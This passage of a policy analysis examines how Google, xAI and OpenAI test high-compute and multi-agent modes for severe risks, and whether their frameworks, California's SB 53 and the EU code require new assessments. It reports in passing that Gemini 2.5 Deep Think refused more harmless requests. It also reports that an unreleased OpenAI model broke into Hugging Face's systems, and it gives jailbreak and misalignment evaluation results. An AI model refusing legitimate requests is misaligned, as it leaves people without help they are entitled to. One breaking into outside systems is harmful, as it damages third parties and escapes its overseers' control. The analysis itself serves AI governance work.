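| Cybersecurity | Alert threshold reached | Alert threshold still met, with somewhat better scores |
| AI research | Critical level not reached | Not reached; about as good as 2.5 Pro overall |
| Deceptive alignment (undermining human control) | Critical level not reached | Not reached; some improvement |

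(The last two results for 2.5 Pro come from the AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT.)

Google could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level for CBRN weapons. After an internal council reviewed the safety case, Google released the product with extra safeguards, including usage monitoring and action against accounts. In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that further analysis had found that Deep Think had not reached the critical level.

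The alert was based mainly on expert judgement. Eight specialists from Google and seven from outside worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed and how much time the model would save. They found that it helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. Deep Think also beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice benchmark, though Google DeepMind considers the knowledge tested by such questions necessary but not sufficient for an attack. OpenAI's biology results for GPT-5 Pro, published six days later, came from question sets, which may miss part of what an expert notices in a longer exchange.

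The extra compute made less difference in cybersecurity. Deep Think solved all 13 medium challenges in one suite but only 3 of the 13 hard ones, and outside testers found its abilities similar to those of earlier models. Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 10 or more attempts succeeded, so 2.5 Pro's results already benefited from repeated attempts, as did o3's in OpenAI's hacking challenges.

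Deep Think is an imperfect parallel to o3-pro because its weights probably differed from those of 2.5 Pro. Google trained it further with new reinforcement learning methods and gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a single attempt by Deep Think earned 60.7% of the points, while the best of 32 attempts by 2.5 Pro earned 31.6%. Selecting among 2.5 Pro's answers would not have produced Deep Think's score, so either the training or a better way of combining attempts must have contributed. Nobody outside Google can tell how much of the CBRN result came from compute alone.

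Google's stated reason for the full tests was an exceptional increase in capability over 2.5 Pro, not the training. By that rule, a large enough gain from compute alone would also require them.

Deep Think also behaved differently from 2.5 Pro. Its rate of content policy violations in text was 16.3 percentage points lower, but its score for following instructions while remaining safe fell by 9.9 points because it refused more harmless requests. The standard model's scores would have been a poor guide to Deep Think's behaviour, though its training may again explain the difference.

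Even in this card, the severe-risk tests used a preliminary version of Deep Think, which had a slightly different prompt and less support for very long answers than the version Google sold. Google judged that the differences did not matter.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think as a setting of Gemini 3 Pro

With Gemini 3, Google began to describe Deep Think more as OpenAI described its high-compute tiers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) calls Deep Think "an optional setting" of Gemini 3 Pro. Subscribers chose Gemini 3 Pro from a menu and switched Deep Think on, and the mode had no model card of its own.

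Google still tested Deep Think mode, even though it shares a model with Gemini 3 Pro. In the card, Google states that severe-risk evaluations in this mode "yielded results consistent with the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment", and it makes a similar statement about content safety. Google had also promised in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* to give safety testers access before subscribers. Google published more than OpenAI did about o3-pro, but without figures readers can't tell whether "consistent" means equal scores or only scores on the same side of every threshold.

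The claim is plausible given Deep Think's smaller gain over the base model. According to Google, Deep Think raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on Humanity's Last Exam without tools from 37.5% to 41.0%, a gain of 3.5 points. The previous Deep Think had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13.2 points on the same test.

Gemini 3 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached, even though it did better than Deep Think on a set of biology research questions and about equally well on virology. Google had revised its framework in September 2025 to put more weight on expected real-world harm than on capability alone. Within about four months, an ordinary Gemini model had caught up with the earlier high-compute mode on these tests. This supports the argument, made about GPT-5.4 Pro, that publishing such a mode's scores helps outsiders forecast future capabilities.

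### The February 2026 upgrade

In February 2026, Google announced "a major upgrade" to its Deep Think mode in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, which included no safety results. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode asked whether he had missed the system card, and said that not having one after such a jump in capability "seems nuts". He added that companies that disclose nothing should not escape the scrutiny given to those that disclose risks.

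Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026) reports Google's reply. By his account, Google corrected an initial statement, then said that the increase did not trigger its framework's requirements, but that it had run additional safety tests anyway and would share them soon. Mowshowitz welcomed the tests but said that both the delay and the claim that they were optional were unacceptable.

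Google's own rule makes that position hard to defend. The November framework report promises a further risk assessment when a new version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". These are the scores:

| Benchmark | First Gemini 3 Deep Think | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Upgraded Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 41.0% | 44.4% | 48.4% |
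| ARC-AGI-2 | 45.1% | 77.1% | 84.6% |

The middle column explains most of the jump on ARC-AGI-2. The upgrade turned out to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a new model that Google released later that month. Customers had therefore been using the high-compute mode of a model that had no card yet, under a name that referred to Gemini 3. The Gemini 3 Pro card did not cover the upgrade, because the upgrade was a different model and not just Gemini 3 Pro with more compute.

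The critics had first assumed that the weights were unchanged. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, replied on that assumption that they were missing the point, because anyone willing to build software that uses more compute could already get capabilities far beyond Deep Think's. He wrote that most safety frameworks date from before using more compute in this way was effective, and that developers should ask what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computation and a very good scaffold. If they did, he argued, releasing Deep Think would probably change little except to give casual users a good scaffold. Brown again called for curves of performance against compute and for revised frameworks in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the ICML machine-learning conference.

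Mowshowitz replied that Google should have done more testing either way. If its scaffold was no better than what users could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar one at the model's release. If the scaffold was much better, it needed its own tests. He also objected that much of the difficulty lies in working out how to spend $1,000 well on one question, so a product that does this for users gives real help to malicious users.

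The two agree more than they seem to. Brown's defence works only if a developer has already tested its standard model with a lot of compute, which he presents as a reform, not as current practice.

### Testing the high-compute mode first

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) then reversed the usual order. Google ran its full severe-risk evaluation mainly in Deep Think mode and used the results for the whole model:

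| Risk area | Setting tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Deep Think | Below the alert threshold; accurate, but incomplete on critical stages |
| Cybersecurity | With and without Deep Think | Alert threshold reached, critical level not |
| Harmful manipulation | Deep Think | Below the alert threshold; no change from Gemini 3 Pro |
| AI research | Deep Think | Below the alert threshold; 1.27 on RE-Bench, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro |
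| Misalignment | Deep Think | Below the alert threshold; near-perfect on three challenges that earlier models could not solve consistently |

(RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research tasks, and its scores are relative to a human-written solution.)

This is close to what Mowshowitz had asked of OpenAI when he reviewed the GPT-5 card. Using the high-compute mode as a proxy for the standard model is also safer than the reverse, because if the high-compute mode does not reach a threshold, the standard model usually won't either.

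Cybersecurity was the exception. Deep Think did considerably worse than the standard model once Google accounted for the cost of computation, and it showed no sign of higher capability even with a large budget. Google had tested both settings there because earlier models had passed the alert threshold. If it had tested only Deep Think, it might have underestimated the model's capability. o3-pro's weak results in agentic coding suggest the same risk.

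The card gives no results without Deep Think for the other areas. The RE-Bench gain therefore reflects both a new model and a new setting, so readers cannot tell how much the extra compute added. Mowshowitz thought the summary "way better than nothing" but too thin for a frontier model.

### Grok 4 Heavy

xAI launched Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025 on a subscription tier of its own. Musk's description, quoted in Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI*, is more specific than anything OpenAI has disclosed about its pro tiers. Several agents work independently and then compare notes. Often only one finds the trick, and it shares it with the others. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Heavy scored 44.4% and Grok 4 scored 38.6%, as Scientific American reported.

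xAI at first published no safety tests for Grok 4 or Grok 4 Heavy, and it did not answer questions from Fortune (2025) about whether a system card existed. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, covers an API version and a web version but does not mention Heavy.

A product's configuration can substantially affect its score. With safeguards removed, Grok 4 correctly answered 60% of virology troubleshooting questions through the API and 71% in the web version, both far above the expert baseline. The card does not explain the 11-point gap, which is larger than most of the gains measured for pro tiers. A score for Heavy could have differed from both.

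On this evidence, Grok 4 Heavy would still not have needed a new category of safeguard. xAI already considered Grok 4's biology knowledge strong enough to require filters against biological and chemical weapons, and reports installing them "across all product surfaces". That should include Heavy, although xAI does not name it.

### Grok 4.20 with one agent and with several

In April 2026, xAI did test a multi-agent mode. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives separate results for one agent and for several on some of the behaviour tests:

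| Test (lower is better) | Single agent | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, with a jailbreak from the user | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Answers changed to fit a user's wrong suggestion | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Responses that shift with the user's stated beliefs | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam | 0.19 | 0.26 |

These are among the few published measurements that bear directly on OpenAI's claim that a standard model's behaviour scores are good proxies for its pro tier. The refusal results support that claim well. If one agent complies with 1% of jailbreaks, at least one of eight independent agents would comply about 8% of the time. The multi-agent mode complied only 2% of the time, so it does not seem to return a compliant answer whenever one agent produces one, unless its agents nearly always fail on the same prompts.

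The system's calibration error, the typical gap between its stated confidence and how often it is right, rose by more than a third. xAI does not explain the increase, but agents that share their conclusions may treat agreement as evidence even when they have all made the same mistake.

xAI left the multi-agent mode out of its tests for severe harm. It ran the biology, chemistry, hacking and manipulation tests with one agent only, and gave no reason. The GPT-5 card had done the opposite, running biology on the pro setting and relying on proxies for behaviour. OpenAI's choice makes more sense, because extra compute is more likely to raise a biology score than to change a refusal rate. xAI also has no multi-agent result for AgentHarm, in which a model with tools receives malicious tasks. A single agent went along with 30% of them.

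### Reasoning effort at xAI and Anthropic

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, has a similar gap for reasoning effort. xAI reports several engineering and coding benchmarks at the "xhigh" setting, but its cybersecurity and biology results come from the lower "high" setting. It may have wanted a fair comparison with Grok 4.5, which had no setting above high. The difference was about one point or less on three of the benchmarks with both scores, but 7 points on a test of circuit design. That same month OpenAI wrote that it runs capability tests at maximum effort.

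The Grok card also contains indirect evidence about Anthropic's testing. Recent Claude models have a "max" effort setting, and the card lists a max-effort score of 78.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws. xAI says it took rivals' scores measured without safeguards from their own system cards where it could, and CyberGym is one of four cybersecurity capability tests in an Anthropic system card. If xAI copied the score and its label from Anthropic, Anthropic ran at least this test at its highest effort setting.

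Testing a model at higher effort does not show what several agents working together would add. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 system card includes multi-agent orchestration among its tests of general capability, alongside search and long documents. Those tests show how useful a group of agents is for ordinary work. To learn whether the group comes closer to a dangerous threshold than one agent does, a developer would have to give it a biology or hacking test.

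## When OpenAI's framework and the law require a new assessment

Critics of the pro-tier releases have asked OpenAI to do three things: test the pro setting, publish the results, and explain any decision not to test. Miles Brundage mainly wanted an explanation for o3-pro, while Zvi Mowshowitz also wanted the results. A rule can require any of these without the others, since a company could test a product thoroughly and keep the results private, or skip the tests and explain why.

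The rules also differ in whether they cover a trained model or a deployment, meaning a particular way of making a model available. A pro tier keeps the weights but changes the deployment, so whether a rule applies can depend on which of the two it refers to.

### The 2023 framework and effective compute

o1 pro mode and o1-pro came out under the first version of OpenAI's rules, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). In it, OpenAI promised to run its evaluations as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change". It named two occasions that would call for new tests: a major algorithmic advance, and growth in "effective compute" by more than a factor of two.

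OpenAI did not define effective compute. The term usually means training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so doubling the efficiency of training counts the same as doubling the compute. By that definition, pro mode added no effective compute, because it involved no further training.

The answer changes if inference compute counts too. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for combining the two, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten and pre-training is the first, largest stage of training:

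effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

o1-pro cost ten times as much per token as o1. If it also used ten times the computation, the formula makes that equivalent to 10^0.7, or about 5 times the training compute, well over the limit of 2. Any tier with more than about 2.7 times the standard inference compute would exceed it. Ord warns against relying too heavily on such formulas, because the benefit depends on the task. The UK AI Security Institute's experiments showed how widely it can vary.

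The broader promise to catch capability changes fits pro mode better. A rise from 78% to 86% on a mathematics competition is hard to call trivial, although OpenAI could have replied that it did not involve a dangerous capability. OpenAI had also said it would judge risk using the "best known capability elicitation techniques", including "language model programs", an older name for scaffolding. In one of the document's example scenarios, staff discover a much better prompting technique, which changes their forecast for a model still in training so much that they call for an urgent review.

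The 2023 framework gave OpenAI good reason to test pro mode but did not commit it to publishing the results. OpenAI promised only to let its board and staff see the reports and decisions, with some redactions.

### Version 2 and the "plausible chance" test

Version 2 took effect in April 2025, in time for o3. Its section on the scope of testing has no compute trigger. Instead, OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks at that level. (A Safeguards Report is an internal document on the protections for a deployment.)

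This is a better test for pro tiers, because it concerns what a system can do and not how OpenAI made it so capable. The result depends on the next level for which OpenAI did not yet have safeguards:

| Pro tier | Next level without safeguards | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | High in biology | Plausible, since o3 was close |
| GPT-5 Pro | High in cybersecurity | Small, since gpt-5-thinking was far below |
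| GPT-5.2 Pro | High in cybersecurity | Unclear; OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 as High three months later |
| GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro | Critical in biology or cybersecurity, or High in self-improvement | Small, judging by GPT-5.5's results |

"Plausible" is a lower bar than "probable". On a natural reading, then, version 2 covered o3-pro, even though o3-pro probably stayed below High.

OpenAI also gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers, and these are less clear:

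- **Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release.** OpenAI gave o3-pro its own name, price and developer page, as it does for a model, but said that the underlying model was o3.
- **An agentic system that substantially advances the frontier.** This might describe ultra, the setting that runs several GPT-5.6 agents at once. It fits o3-pro poorly, given its weak results in agentic coding.
- **A significant change in deployment conditions.** The change must make the existing report "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI mentions fine-tuning access, released weights and significant new features, but not extra compute.
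- **An incremental update with an "unexpectedly significant" gain.** OpenAI designed the pro tiers to be more capable, so their gains were hardly unexpected.

The framework's clause on testing at the highest tier of settings is relevant to the third example. The o3 report would still have applied when o3-pro arrived if OpenAI had already tested o3 with something like o3-pro's compute. Otherwise, the new tier exposed a gap in the report. The public card does not fully describe how OpenAI tested o3.

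Under a footnote in OpenAI's framework, models that the company distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below High capability ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly. This gives OpenAI some support, because it would be odd to treat unchanged weights more strictly than fine-tuned ones. But the exception is relevant to o3-pro, which OpenAI was advertising as more capable than o3.

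Under the framework, "every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations", OpenAI's automated tests, before deployment. This requirement applies to a "model", whereas the section on scope refers to a "deployment". OpenAI could therefore argue that o3 was the covered model and had already undergone the tests, even if o3-pro was a new deployment. But the clause on changed deployments would then have little effect, because a changed deployment of an existing model would never need new tests.

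In ambiguous cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. It may have decided that o3-pro was outside the framework, or that o3's results were enough. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary, but the public has no such right.

### What version 2 promises to publish

OpenAI promises to release information about its test results for "major deployments", a term it does not define. This information includes the scope of testing, the evaluations in each risk area and the reasoning behind the decision to deploy. OpenAI may summarise or redact it to protect safety or intellectual property.

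The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI planned to publish its internal capability and safeguards reports with each new model launch. But in the framework, OpenAI promises only information about the results, not the reports. A release could also need testing without being major enough to require a public account.

If a pro tier is a major deployment, OpenAI should state whether it tested that tier when it describes "the scope of testing performed." It did so in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but not in those for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Even if OpenAI treated the standard and pro versions as one major deployment, the scope of testing for that deployment would still have to include the pro version.

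*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the framework requires and which it only encourages or allows. It concludes that the framework guarantees no mitigation practices. The paper covers mitigation, but the framework's clauses on testing leave OpenAI similar freedom. An outsider who thinks o3-pro had a plausible chance of reaching High cannot make OpenAI act on that view.

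### Changes during 2026

OpenAI began rewriting the framework in the summer of 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the aim as bringing safeguards together across training and deployment. The announcement does not mention pro tiers or specify when extra inference compute would require new tests.

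In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, the top level. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a risk is acceptable. It said such documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. A pro tier that runs existing weights would not need a safety case under this proposal, because it involves no new training run.

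In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the document, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI publishes system cards for its frontier models at release, and its most capable models undergo outside testing.

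A pro tier released with its standard version would presumably be part of the same review. One added later, as o3-pro was, would not move the model to a new stage, so it would not automatically trigger a review. But according to the news summary, OpenAI has stricter controls in research partly because researchers sometimes use larger setups than the public can, such as 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The same reasoning would support another review whenever OpenAI greatly increases the compute available to customers.

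### California's SB 53

Until 2026, OpenAI's promises about testing in the United States were voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a public transparency report for the release of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The report is due before or at the time of release (Mayer Brown, 2025).

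The law's effective date excludes most of the disputed cases. OpenAI had already released o1 pro mode, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, and it released GPT-5.2 Pro three weeks before the law took effect. The first OpenAI pro tier released under the law was GPT-5.4 Pro, in March 2026.

The law does not define "substantially modified", so it is unclear whether extra inference compute counts as a modification. It defines a frontier model by training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not inference. This suggests that a modification means a change to the trained model, so a pro tier with the same weights would not qualify.

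One can argue for the broader reading because OpenAI itself called o1 pro mode "a version of o1", and the law covers modified versions. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) also calls for more transparency and for developers to take care in proportion to foreseeable risks. If extra compute took a model across a dangerous threshold, a report on the weaker setting would not serve those aims well. Still, the narrower reading seems more likely to prevail, since the pro setting changes how OpenAI runs the model without changing the model itself.

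The question has not mattered much for OpenAI so far, because it released GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro on the same days as their standard versions, when the new underlying model needed a report anyway. The remaining question was how much OpenAI had to report about the pro tier. ZwillGen explains that every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages, and that developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes the reports as summarising risk assessments, outside evaluations and mitigations, so a company that has not assessed its pro tier has no results for that tier to summarise.

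Google's February 2026 upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think is a harder case. It ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a new model whose model card Google had not yet published. If that model met the law's definition, a report could have been due when subscribers received it because its weights were new, regardless of the extra inference compute. Whether one was due depends on facts such as the model's training compute and how much it differed from Gemini 3 Pro.

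SB 53 affects the duty to test only indirectly. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft did "not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans. The final bill requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with its own framework, according to the California Legislature's analysis. If a company promises in that framework to test its pro tiers, the law requires it to do so.

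In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under the California law, rather than the Preparedness Framework. Like the Preparedness Framework, it states that one-time tests give a lower bound on capability, but it omits the clause about testing at the highest tier of settings. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. The promise to test at the highest settings, which is the most relevant to pro tiers, may therefore still be voluntary.

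SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they decide that a modification is substantial enough for a report. OpenAI could use this description to settle whether pro tiers need one, but its governance framework has no such criterion for California. In the closest passage, OpenAI says only that it "may" run "lighter-touch" evaluations "from time to time", when it releases an updated model or believes that a model's risk profile has materially changed. A short run of the biology tests on a pro tier would fit that description well.

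The law's reliance on training compute could change. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reports that California's technology department must begin reviewing the definition of "frontier model" by January 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, was due to take effect in 2027, after all these releases.

### The EU code of practice

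The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet those duties, and OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly for that purpose. The duties began on 2 August 2025, after OpenAI released o3-pro and five days before it released GPT-5.

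Under the code, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined this justification. The code lists increased inference compute, further post-training and new tools as examples of what might materially change a model's capabilities. It also treats inference compute as part of eliciting a model's capabilities in testing.

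This makes the EU code the rule that applies most directly to pro tiers. Extra compute can require an update even if the weights stay the same, but only if the change is material and weakens the case for accepting the risk. Scoring a few points higher on biology evaluations would be unlikely to weaken that case for a model that already has High safeguards, but it might for a model just below High, as o3 was.

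In its summary of the rule, OpenAI gives only further post-training as an example of a material change in capabilities. It separately mentions changes in how a model is used or built into OpenAI's systems, if they materially increase risk. A pro tier could fall under the second category, but OpenAI doesn't mention inference compute, which is unhelpful because so many of its products differ mainly in how much of it they use.

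OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will not update a report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. A new pro tier will rarely be reviewed this way before the next model comes out, since OpenAI released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within six months of one another.

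Outsiders also have little way of knowing whether OpenAI updated a Model Report for a pro tier, because that report goes to the regulator, while the public gets the system card. European law can therefore impose a stricter duty to assess changes than California law does without giving the public any more information.

### Testing, publishing and explaining

For a pro tier that adds only inference compute, the four sets of rules impose quite different duties:

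| Rule | Test the pro tier | Publish the results | Explain a decision not to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 framework | If its capabilities change more than trivially | No promise | No promise |
| OpenAI's version 2 | If it might plausibly reach a level without safeguards | For a "major deployment" | Internally; publicly only through the scope of testing |
| California's SB 53 | If the developer's own framework requires it | Probably not for extra compute alone | Only general criteria for "substantially modified" |
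| EU code of practice | If the change undermines the earlier risk assessment | Mainly to the regulator | No separate duty |

The last column is the weakest, although an explanation takes the least effort of the three to provide. OpenAI's sentence about strong proxies in the GPT-5 card took little effort and gave critics a claim to examine. A general duty to explain would also avoid the argument over whether a pro tier is a new model. A developer would list the settings it sells, state which ones it tested and give a reason for each one it did not test.

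If a model is just below a threshold and its pro tier scores noticeably higher on related tests, the developer cannot show that the pro tier is also below the threshold just by stating that the two share weights. The duty to test matters most in this situation, and publication lets outsiders check the developer's judgement.

### Rules based on training compute

Ord's concern extends beyond pro tiers to thresholds based on training compute, which regulators use to single out the few potentially dangerous models. He points out that a model trained with 10^24 operations, below both the EU's threshold and California's, might perform like one trained with 10^27 if its users had 10,000 times as much inference compute. His rule of thumb gives nearly the same figure, 10^26.8 (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8).

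Ord cautioned that many techniques for using more inference compute reach a plateau, beyond which adding compute achieves nothing, and that raising the plateau takes substantial research. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual compute might waste most of it. He still expected the plateaus to rise quickly, noting that OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The UK AI Security Institute's later experiments support both points, since some scores levelled off early and others were still rising at the highest compute budgets.

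OpenAI already treats its leading models as covered by regulation. The problem for its pro tiers is that a rule based on training compute does not trigger a new assessment when the developer later sells the same model with ten times the inference compute.

Adding inference compute to the threshold would be awkward because it varies with every request, while a model's training compute is fixed. Ord observes that such a rule would depend on how people use a model as well as on which model it is. He suggests a lower training threshold for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference compute, but acknowledges that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

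*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) looks for ways to govern inference directly. It sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates 15 of them as having the necessary technology in commercial use. That rating does not mean they would work as regulation. Ansari finds none of the mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, and warns that fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five.

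Ansari writes that three existing or emerging schemes, including the EU's training-compute threshold, do not address inference. This is true of the threshold itself, but the EU code does address inference once a model is covered. Ansari also distinguishes among the company that trains a model, the one that serves it and whoever builds software around it, because these may be different parties. A pro tier is one of the easier cases for a regulator because OpenAI does all three. It knows how much compute each answer uses and can test the exact system that customers will receive.

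In September 2026, OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". Such a law could cover a pro tier without counting operations or deciding whether the model is new. Lawmakers would still have to specify how much compute a model may use in capability tests, since it can fall below a threshold with less compute and exceed it with more.
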